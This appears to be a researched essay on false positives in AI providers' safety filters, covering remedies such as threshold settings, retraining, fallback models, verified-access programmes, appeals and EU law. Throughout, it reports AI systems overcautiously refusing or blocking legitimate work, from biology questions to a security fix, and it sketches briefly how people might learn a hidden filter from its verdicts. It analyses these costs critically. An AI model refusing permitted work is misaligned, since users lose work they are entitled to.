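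*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision maker who keeps updating a classifier. People cannot see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of past versions, in which each version counts *γ* times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the current version multiplies the decision maker's mistakes. In some situations the multiplier is 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. In others, it is the largest number of different starting inputs that people can alter into the same one. The result assumes that some classifier would make no mistakes and that the decision maker learns the right answer after every case. A provider has neither advantage, so the multipliers can't be used to forecast its mistakes, but they are a warning that secrecy can backfire.

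Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) find in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* that the best policy is generally to disclose some information about a classifier, but not all of it. In their model, the decision maker announces several possible classifiers and secretly chooses one. For example, a company might tell applicants that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are strong in both are ready for either test, but those who are weak in either must prepare for both or risk failing. This can discourage weak candidates more than strong ones. However, for a given classifier, adding more possibilities never reduces the effort that deserving people need to be sure of passing, and may increase it. Hiding only the threshold has a limited effect in their model.

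Someone trying to evade a filter doesn't need a guarantee of success if failed attempts take little time or effort. The assumption that people act only when success is certain is therefore a poor fit for someone who can resubmit a picture in ten seconds.

How long a filter's rules stay secret also depends on how many of its decisions people can observe. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulated people who start with a list of classifiers that might be in use and narrow it down by observing verdicts. With a single fixed classifier, the decision maker's advantage from secrecy disappeared within 100 observations. A system that picks a classifier at random for each case was more resistant, because even people who know all the options can't know which one they will face. Real filters are more complicated than the decision trees in this experiment, and outsiders don't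 start with a short list of candidates, so working out a real filter would probably take more than 100 observations. But a large provider returns millions of verdicts, so secrecy about a fixed filter is unlikely to last if attackers share what they see, while an honest user learns hardly anything from two blocked pictures.

These are all mathematical models or simulations, and the closest evidence about real people comes from social media. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, where moderators sometimes explain why they have removed a post. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from automated tools worked about as well as those from people. These users had probably learned the rules, since the explanations often taught a community's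 norms, though they could instead have learned to avoid detection. That is encouraging for providers who want to explain their rules, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they explained their filters' quirks.

### Advice compared with review

Whether advice does more good than harm depends on how many people it helps with harmless content and how many with prohibited content. The hypothetical filter from earlier wrongly blocked 9,990 harmless images and rightly blocked 950 prohibited ones. Suppose the provider publishes advice that gets 80% of the harmless images and 50% of the prohibited ones through on a second attempt. That releases 7,992 harmless images and 475 that are still prohibited. The advice is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 17 times the damage of an erroneous block, since 7,992 / 475 is 16.8.

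Now suppose that the provider has people review the blocked images instead, and that they release 98% of the harmless ones and, by mistake, 5% of the prohibited ones. They would then release about 9,790 harmless images and 47.5 prohibited ones. Leaving aside the cost of review, this is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 206 times as bad as an erroneous block. In the table, one unit of benefit is the damage that one erroneous block does.

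| Damage of a miss, relative to an erroneous block | Net benefit of advice | Net benefit of review, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7,517 | 9,743 |
| 10 times | 3,242 | 9,315 |
| 50 times | −15,758 | 7,415 |
| 300 times | −134,508 | −4,460 |

Review does better than advice in every row because it releases more harmless images and a tenth as many prohibited ones. But somebody has to check 10,940 images, while advice costs the provider almost nothing. If a miss is ten times as bad as an erroneous block, review is better as long as checking one image costs less than about 0.56 units. If both errors are equally bad, the limit falls to about 0.2. Paying a reviewer may well cost more than that for a blocked holiday snapshot, which the user can quickly replace with another. If a miss is 300 times as bad, the provider should offer neither advice nor review and leave the blocks in place,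 unless its reviewers can make fewer mistakes.

These percentages are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. The most important correction is for people who would have got through without advice. If 40% of the prohibited images and 30% of the harmless ones would have passed on a second attempt anyway, the advice adds only 95 prohibited images and 4,995 harmless ones. It then does more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as an erroneous block. Defenders of openness have this situation in mind, where attackers already know the tricks. The case for advice is weaker if honest users are the ones more likely to succeed without it. If 70% of the harmless images and 20% of the prohibited ones would have passed anyway, the limit drops to 3.5 times.

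The kind of advice matters about as much. Suppose the help page's advice is to remove what breaks the rules, and 400 of the 475 people with prohibited images do so. Only 75 misses remain, and the limit rises from 17 to about 107. Those 400 people also end up with images that the rules allow, a benefit the calculation doesn't include.

Advice is also easier to justify when prohibited content is rare. In the example, one image in a thousand is prohibited. If one in a hundred were, the same filter would make 9,900 erroneous blocks and 9,500 correct ones, and the advice would be worthwhile only if a miss did less than 1.7 times the damage of an erroneous block. A provider could therefore reasonably give advice to customers of a medical image library that it would not give to users of an anonymous image generator.

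Published advice can also attract more people with prohibited content. Suppose it leads people to submit another 2,000 prohibited images. The filter misses 100 of them on the first attempt and blocks 1,900, half of which pass on the second. Together with the original 475, that makes 1,525 misses, and the limit falls to about 5. If the provider responds by tightening the filter, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, some of the 7,992 harmless images will be blocked again.

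A provider could measure most of these numbers. It could have people check a random sample of blocked images, along with any edited versions that later passed, and count how many were harmless and how many were still prohibited. It could also give the advice to only some users at first, to see how many people with harmless images and how many with prohibited ones get through without it.

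## Which remedies leave the user's content unchanged?

A provider can fix false positives without asking users to edit their prompts or images. It can retrain the classifier, pass blocked requests to a weaker model, loosen the filter for people whose identity and work it has checked, or let customers adjust the filter themselves. This avoids teaching users to disguise prohibited content. These remedies can still let prohibited content through, and some require users to spend money or time or give up privacy.

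### Adjusting the filter

In its guide for Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation service, Microsoft tells customers to first confirm the error by checking the context of the flagged content and comparing the content with Microsoft's definitions of each harm category and severity level. If the block was wrong, customers can change the severity at which the filter acts or define a custom category to fit their own rules. If the problem persists, Microsoft asks for a report with the content and its context, the reason for the flag, an explanation of why it was wrong, the adjustments already tried, and logs or screenshots.

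Until that report, the customer makes all the decisions, so changing a setting can fix an error the same day. In dw-eastwind's case, Azure rated an order for a gas detection tube as medium severity. Blocking only high severity would have let the order through with the product's name intact. It would also have let through everything else rated medium in that category, from everyone who used the quotation system. A custom category would not have fixed the error on its own, because it adds a check without removing the existing ones. It helps only if the customer also loosens the built-in category it is meant to replace.

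In the earlier hypothetical stream of 1,000,000 images, moving from the middle threshold to the high one releases 8,991 harmless images and 150 prohibited ones. That is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 60 times the damage of an erroneous block. The limit rises to about 600 times for a customer such as a museum archive, where perhaps one image in 10,000 is prohibited instead of one in 1,000. This difference is the main argument for letting customers choose their own thresholds. The main argument against it is that a customer who sells an image generator profits from fewer blocks, while other people may suffer from the misses.

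Providers therefore limit the settings. On Azure, customers can turn the filters off only if Microsoft approves their application for modified filters. Even with the filters off, the model itself can still refuse, which probably explains why Yoshioka's one-word prompt failed.

OpenAI's image API has a moderation setting that developers can turn to "low". The developer in *API Issue* did so and asked for six pictures of a gothic aerobics programme, with performers in leotards. OpenAI's system rejected the request after generation, in the sexual category, and returned no pictures. The low setting evidently leaves some checks on finished images in place. The error message included the stage and category, but the developer says the API sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without explanation.

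Google lets developers choose whether generated pictures may show faces and how strictly to filter several kinds of content, but its child-safety protections are fixed. One of those protections may well have blocked the service that shows clothes on children. If so, its developer could not have fixed the problem by changing a setting, though fixed filters make sense where a single miss would be terrible.

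### Retraining the classifier

A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed harmful content, while changing a filter's setting reduces one but increases the other. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and planned to narrow the filter later. Over several weeks that summer, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it.

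In those tests, Anthropic found about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. The update was meant for clinicians and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

Anthropic published much less about misses. It wrote that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (research that can be used for good or harm), but it gave no miss rate. The 85% figure alone can't show whether the filter lets more dangerous requests through. Suppose an 85% cut reduced the 10,940 blocks in the hypothetical example to 1,641. Those could be all 950 of the original correct blocks and 691 errors, or 800 correct blocks and 841 errors. The percentage would be the same, but in the second case the filter would miss 150 more prohibited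 items.

The later figure for cybersecurity is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of Fable 5's successor, describes it in the summary as 60% fewer false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated that. Further down, the announcement describes the same figure as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable to look for software vulnerabilities.

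If an intervention disappears because the rules changed, the classifier was applying the old rules correctly. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times: 40 times on vulnerability searches that the old rules restricted, 50 times by mistake, and 10 times on other restricted work. If the new rules remove the first 40 and retraining removes 20 of the mistakes, interventions fall by 60% but mistakes fall by only 40%, so the 60% doesn't measure accuracy. Users benefit from both changes, and allowing defenders to find vulnerabilities may be the bigger gain.

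Anthropic also commissioned tests of the cybersecurity filter from two outside organisations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These results are useful evidence about determined attackers, but they don't show how often the filter misses an ordinary prohibited request.

Users can help with retraining by reporting errors. Anthropic asks them to click "Send feedback" when a block seems unrelated to its restricted subjects or keeps interrupting legitimate work, and says these reports help it narrow the filters. Someone has to check the reports, because users can also report correct blocks as mistakes. Developers also need records of what the filter blocked. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps data from the two models for 30 days, and sometimes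 longer. The stated purposes include catching new attacks and reducing false positives.

Retraining unblocks a whole class of harmless requests together, but it is slow. Fable's biology users waited about two months, and customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for the update.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Fallback helps immediately and requires no evidence from the user. In Anthropic's apps, the system reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it unchanged to a weaker model. Opus has its own filters, so it may block the request too.

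Developers have more to do, because they have to ask for fallback in every API request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that no setting covers a whole account. If a program's retry button builds its own request without asking for fallback, the user gets a refusal. When the guide appeared in June, automatic fallback did not work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so customers there had to run the fallback in their own software.

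Switching models in a long conversation is normally expensive because the new model has to process everything again. Anthropic usually charges 1.25 or 2 times the base price for that text, but after a block it charges a tenth of the base price for text that Fable had already stored. For 100,000 stored tokens, the customer pays as much as for 10,000 ordinary ones instead of 125,000 or more. Developers who run the fallback themselves get the discount only if they claim it within five minutes and keep the messages, instructions and tools identical to those in the blocked request, so Anthropic is in effect rewarding them for leaving the input alone.

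The larger drawback is lower-quality work. Anthropic also offers vetted users Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The safeguards thus seem to have lowered the score by about five percentage points, even though Opus models completed the tasks that Fable's filters interrupted. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 29.0%. That benchmark covers more than biology, but the gap suggests how much quality a biologist may lose when a request falls back to Opus.

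Fallback can also lead to more erroneous blocks. If it makes each one a tenth as harmful, the probability at which the filter should block falls from about 0.1% in the earlier example to about 0.01%. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with such broad filters. The tradeoff is reasonable for someone asking about cholesterol, since Opus can answer that well, but it serves a virologist poorly.

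Anthropic's apps show the switch, unlike the safeguard the company briefly hid in June. People who use Claude through another company's product may not see it. Bricken and colleagues note that if Fable's filter acts before any text appears, a streamed reply begins with the Opus answer, and no event marks the change. The developer can find the switch in the usage record, but has to decide whether to tell the user. OpenAI also sends some requests to a fallback model, and lists this among the things customers may see when a request looks like a cybersecurity risk.

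### Verified access

A weaker model is of little use to people whose work needs the strong one. Their requests may also look dangerous however they phrase them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask the same question about those components, so the right response depends on who is asking and why. Verified access lets the provider check this instead of relying on the user's word.

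In its warning for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told users whose chats it had flagged for possible cybersecurity risk to try rephrasing the request, and directed those who needed authorisation for security work to its access programme. Rephrasing takes seconds, but attackers can do it too. Users who get verified through the programme wait longer but can leave their request unchanged.

Anthropic began by giving Mythos 5 to a small group of selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in June 2026, in collaboration with the US government. *Cyber Verification Program* describes the larger scheme Anthropic runs now, which has three levels of access. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels that reduce refusals, Blue and Red.

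| Level of access | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business registration, description of the work, account security | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | The same, plus proof of security-testing work and stricter controls, including staff background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
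| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems | The same, plus a review with the US government | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults on eligible paid plans | Identity or organisation, intended work; a physical security key for individuals | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Organisation, security capabilities, intended work | None given |

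Anthropic's Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the tools for them, and is open to up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids. Every level prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Filters for other subjects, including biology, still apply.

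To apply, an administrator signs in to Anthropic's verification portal, identifies the organisation, describes the security work, confirms the required controls and accepts the terms. Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. After approval, administrators on most business plans have to turn on access for the right people. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

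OpenAI's approval also has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. Even then, OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for anyone with only Blue access. Individuals cannot apply for Red access, so an independent researcher has to use an older model to get fewer refusals.

The programmes for biology are more restricted. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. It also told grant applicants that it would consider exemptions for some rare-disease projects it funds. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that permit more biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements, which request an application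 through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use before allowing more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. It still monitors approved institutions and blocks help with weapons.

Neither company's programme pages give the number of applications or the share approved. This is a serious gap, because wrongly refusing an applicant is also a false positive, and all of that person's blocked work stays blocked. Verified access would be a good remedy for most professionals if 5% of applicants were refused, but it would be too unpredictable to rely on if 50% were.

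### Waiting for approval

In July 2026, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. It raised the target to seven in an early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, and later set separate targets for each level. High demand has since delayed Red Team reviews beyond two weeks.

In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a project. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer looked at the verification programme and objected to the wait, the data retention, the request for an identity document and the chance of refusal. The open-weights model GLM 5.3 did the job instead. Developers can download such models and run them without the original provider's filters, so the engineer argues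 that Anthropic's restrictions do not hinder criminals.

Anthropic responds that ordinary secure development needs no approval, and that anyone can use its general models to find flaws in their own code and patch known ones. If so, at least part of what happened to the engineer may have been a false positive, and an access programme is a clumsy way to correct those. The engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against the company's own services. Anthropic does restrict that, and Defense Access covers it. A two-day wait is reasonable for planning next month's work but too long when a service is already under attack. The argument about criminals is right for tasks that open models do well, but weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

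Users can't easily tell an error from an intended block. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to help a security writer understand a worm that targeted Claude Code itself, and directed the writer to the verification programme. The general rules restrict malware analysis, so the filter was probably working as Anthropic intended, even though the refusal looks absurd.

### Handing over documents and data

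Anyone who applies to Anthropic as an individual needs a government photo ID and a phone in case a live selfie is required. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported in June that the company had added facial geometry templates to the data it may collect for identity checks. If someone's facial data leaks, they can't change their face the way they could change a password.

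Anthropic replies that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems, though its staff can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. The contract limits Persona to providing verification and improving fraud prevention, and requires it to delete the data within set limits. These precautions are sensible, but the applicant still has to trust a second company.

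Businesses worry more about their prompts, which may contain unreleased code. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations whose contracts stopped Anthropic from keeping their data. The programme still requires retention by default so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, but organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can now join. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would keep the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer, who would carry out any human review by default. This would address much of the concern for large companies but is unlikely to help individual researchers.

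### Who is left out

Small users have fewer options. Anthropic's programme is not available on its free plan, and individuals can apply only for Defense Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers, which rules out most people who work alone. Access through other companies' products can be narrower still. According to a reply to a user of the programming tool Cursor in the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, the option was open to enterprise teams but not to individual plans.

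OpenAI requires individuals to own a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Daybreak isn't available in every region. If verification fails, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI has also made mistakes in verification. After correcting a technical problem, it removed Blue access from some individual accounts, apologised, and asked those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. A user who had done everything right could therefore lose access through OpenAI's fault.

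The security requirements protect approved accounts, which are valuable to thieves, and a physical key is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Defense Access is open to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another way to reach small users. Most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets an attacker try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or security alert has much less control. An approved security firm can apply to run Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over the results, so the customer never prompts the model. A small business can then get its software fixed without passing the checks itself, though it must pay the firm and cannot explore a problem freely.

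### Applicants who lie

It is easier to verify applicants' identities from documents than their intentions. Suppose 1,000,000 people want help with sensitive work, 1,000 of them mean harm, and everyone applies for access. The table shows how many applicants the programme approves under different assumptions. The last column shows how much worse it must be to approve a malicious applicant than to refuse an honest one before the programme does more harm than good.

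| Assumption | Honest people approved | Malicious people approved | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of honest and 2% of malicious applicants | 899,100 | 20 | About 45,000 times |
| Approves 90% of honest and 30% of malicious applicants | 899,100 | 300 | About 3,000 times |
| The same, but only 5% of honest and 50% of malicious people apply | 44,955 | 150 | About 300 times |

The numbers are invented, but the last row shows a real risk. A long application may deter more honest people than people with a serious plan, because honest people can manage with a weaker model. Extra paperwork improves a programme only if it exposes enough liars to make up for the honest people it drives away.

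Providers also have safeguards beyond the application. Anthropic keeps data to monitor approved users and can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and about places where someone could compel or divert access. Those factors are weak evidence of an applicant's honesty, so some honest applicants will fail because of their customers or their country.

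Even close attention to someone's work may not show whether it is legitimate. According to One News Page's *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Bioweapons-Related Claude AI Use* (2026), Anthropic cut off scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, because it could not determine whether their research was legitimate. If it was, they lost access by mistake, and their credentials could not prevent that. Cutting off access may be the right choice under uncertainty when the weapons could kill many people, but the case shows that proof of identity and a university affiliation are weak evidence that research is legitimate.

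### Runway's refusal to make exceptions

Runway avoids these problems by exempting nobody. It tells users in *Why is my input getting content moderated?* that it cannot allowlist (exempt from the filter) an account or a subject, whatever their intent or final project. Support staff cannot turn moderation off for a project either. Customers therefore don't have to send in passports for an exemption, and a dishonest customer cannot talk the staff into one.

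Exempting a whole account from a video service's filter can be risky. Runway could confirm that a swimwear retailer is a real business, but that would not establish that every woman in its future uploads had agreed to appear. Allowlisting a subject would be riskier because it would also loosen the filter for unverified users.

False positives repeatedly affect the same people. A swimwear retailer may be wrongly blocked with every new collection, while a holidaymaker may be wrongly blocked once a year. Under Runway's system of charges and suspensions, a retailer that has broken no rule can pay for the same error many times and eventually lose its account. A narrower exception, for a single picture that someone at Runway had checked, would remove much of that burden without exempting the retailer's next upload.

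## What can appeals and human review achieve?

An appeal could get the swimwear retailer's picture unblocked without exempting its account or changing the background. A reviewer compares the picture with the rules and reverses the block if the filter was wrong. For this to work, the retailer needs the reason for the block, a case number, a reviewer who can overrule the filter, and an answer while the collection is still on sale. The correction also has to last, or the filter may block the same picture again the following week.

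Few AI companies offer all of this for a single blocked request. Their formal appeal procedures mostly cover suspended or closed accounts.

### From the notice to the outcome

The developer in *Just trying to help report errors* could not find a form for contesting OpenAI's rejection of an image request. "Mark G.", apparently from OpenAI, confirmed in a reply that the right way to submit the request ID was through the support chat or by email, and agreed that the process was more confusing than it should be.

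A developer in *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?* tried the support chat after OpenAI rejected a prompt for an art photograph of a woman wrapped in transparent plastic film. The error labelled the prompt sexual. The support bot sent the developer to the help centre, which showed no way to contact anyone. The bot then said that OpenAI had no formal appeal process through the API, and suggested removing anything that might trigger the filter. Other users had to explain how to ask the bot for a human.

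It is debatable whether that block was an error. The developer insisted that the prompt did not ask for nudity, but another user pointed out that it asked for transparent plastic that revealed the woman's form. A reviewer could have decided the question and explained the rule, which would have helped the developer even if the block stood.

D-ID offers manual review for pictures of recognisable people to customers on its Advanced plan who have the rights to the picture. Its legal team does the checking, and a contract can settle whether the customer has those rights. For pictures flagged as sexual, violent or offensive, D-ID describes only an automatic block, so the swimwear retailer would have no way to appeal.

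Stability AI, which makes image generators, asks users to report false positives through its support portal and does not charge them for images that its filter blurs by mistake. It uses the reports to refine the filter but does not promise a decision on the reported image, so a report may help later users more than the person who sent it.

Appeals also may not bring a prompt reply or an explanation. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for appeals and complaints, with longer for complex cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* warns banned users that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* says the company "may" notify people of its reasons when it acts against their content or activity. The actions listed there include restricting accounts, stopping people from sharing content and removing forum posts,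 but not blocking a single prompt.

People often cannot tell whether a human has read their appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of cybersecurity staff describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT before OpenAI closed the account. The recruiter appealed and received a case number, a rejection and notice that OpenAI would consider no further appeals, and concluded from the standard wording that nobody had reviewed the case. The wording is weak evidence of that, because a company can send a form letter after a careful review, but it left the recruiter with no way to know what to dispute.

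Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that in March Meta openly expanded AI's power to judge both rule violations and appeals, and later laid off people who did that work. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and has nearly a million followers, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

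Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the accounts in the news reports. If those figures are right, AI may well be the better choice for the first decision. But an appeal is meant to catch that decision's mistakes, and a second model trained on similar data will probably share many of them. A human reviewer who makes more mistakes overall could still correct more of the first model's errors.

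A successful appeal may not last, either. Constantin describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, then restored a second time. For uploaded pictures, a provider could store a fingerprint of the exact file with the reviewer's decision and let the same file through next time. The filter would still check a changed version, because its fingerprint would not match. Fingerprinting works less well for image generators, which produce a new picture on each attempt.

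### What a reversal rate measures

Anthropic publishes some of the clearest figures on appeals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier rows in the table come from Anthropic's reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
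|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026, while the number of bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, but more generous reviewers or better-founded appeals would also have raised the success rate. The figures also include bans unrelated to safety filters, such as those for signing up from a country Anthropic does not serve.

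The appeal figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed and nobody outside Anthropic knows how they differed from the rest. If the 42,000 people who won their appeals were the only ones banned by mistake, Anthropic was wrong in 0.37% of cases. If the people who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total is about 1.2 million.

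The same difficulty applies to blocked content. Let *e* be the share of blocks that are errors, *a* the share of wrongly blocked people who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly blocked people who appeal. If reviewers never make a mistake, the reversal rate is

*R* = *e* · *a* / (*e* · *a* + (1 − *e*) · *b*)

Two filters can have almost the same reversal rate on appeal even when 91% of one filter's blocks are errors and only 10% of the other's are. The hypothetical filter from earlier made 9,990 erroneous blocks and 950 correct ones. If 2% of the wrongly blocked people appeal and 20% of the rightly blocked people do, reviewers will reverse about 200 of 390 appealed blocks, or 51%. A much better filter might make 1,000 erroneous blocks and 9,000 correct ones. If 10% of the wrongly blocked people appeal and 1% of the rightly blocked people do, reviewers will reverse 100 of 190 appealed blocks,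 or 53%.

Appeal figures are easy to misread as error rates. YouTube's first copyright transparency report, which covered the first half of 2021, counted about 722 million claims made through Content ID, YouTube's automatic matching system. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of these claims and won 60% of the disputes, so that about 0.3% of all claims were overturned. Neither the 60% nor the 0.3% is the share of claims that were wrong, because most uploaders never disputed theirs.

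Results from outside review are also hard to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social media platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. But most of those cases were about content the platform had left up (possible misses), and the centre sided with the user in 63% of them. The rate was 52% for content that a platform had removed, and 48% for removals under the rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, where the centre reversed 111 decisions and upheld 118.

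In 7,378 cases, or 72% of the centre's decisions, the platform didn't send the content, so the centre decided for the user by default, without a review. Counting these defaults would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%. The rate was more than three-quarters in the centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). If that figure includes defaults, the later 59% isn't evidence that platforms improved.

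A provider can still learn from reversed decisions by reading them case by case. A sudden cluster of successful appeals about gas detection tubes, for example, would reveal a fault that an overall rate hides, and each reversed decision can become a training example. To estimate how often the filter errs, however, the provider needs a random sample that includes blocks that nobody appealed.

### What European law requires

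The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of these steps. Three of its articles deal with people whose content or accounts a company has restricted.

| Article | Who has to comply | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information at a user's request | A specific statement of reasons, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision |
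| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public | A free complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision, with qualified staff supervising the outcome |
| 21 | Online platforms | Access to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind the platform |

Most small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. Under Article 20, a platform may not use automation alone to decide complaints. Since Hanson works from Portugal, Meta should have had qualified staff supervising the answer to her complaint, however much of the work AI did.

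The act has no separate category for chatbots or image generators, so whether it applies depends on the feature. A public gallery of generated pictures stores what users choose to publish and shows it to others, as an online platform does. A private request that a filter blocks before the model answers doesn't fit that description, because nobody has published anything.

The companies' reports roughly follow this line. OpenAI's report for 2024 lists measures such as disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results, restricting access to GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) and removing forum posts. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary reports under Articles 15(1) and 24(1). Article 24(1) applies to online platforms, so the company evidently accepts that part of its service is one. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that some aspects of Claude.ai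 fall under the act and says that others do not, without listing them. It describes its model training and prompt classifiers as protections that also apply to the aspects outside the act.

As of late 2026, Articles 20 and 21 cover features of AI services that publish users' content, but probably not an ordinary blocked prompt. The scope of Article 17 is less clear. A chatbot that keeps an uploaded picture in a user's history is arguably storing it at the user's request, so a company that closes the account over that picture may have to give the user a statement of reasons. The argument is weaker for a prompt that the filter rejects at once. A service's size doesn't change this, because the act's extra duties for very large services concern matters such as systemic risks and audits, not whether a private prompt counts as published.

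Even where the law clearly applies, it can be slow and hard to enforce. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre sided with the photographer and recommended showing the picture to adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026. Restoring a picture that late is still useful for a portfolio, but would be too late for a seasonal catalogue.

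People who lost their accounts did worse. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed to decide properly in fewer than 150 of them. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the content. An AI company that quickly deletes prompts to protect users' privacy would create the same problem, because reviewers could not read them. The centre does not currently cover AI services, so a ChatGPT user entitled to outside review would need to find another certified body.

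### Suspected child sexual abuse images

For most blocked pictures, the user can attach the file to an appeal, show it to a colleague or ask an outside body to review it. None of this is safe when a filter flags a picture as possible child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most places, and that each viewing victimises the child again. A user who is sure that a picture is innocent may be wrong about the law, and could spread an illegal image by sending it to a support desk. Resubmitting it may trigger another flag. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept these cases.

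The provider's trained staff therefore have to review the copy it already holds, using restricted tools. The user can submit an explanation and records, such as a doctor's letter, without sending the picture again.

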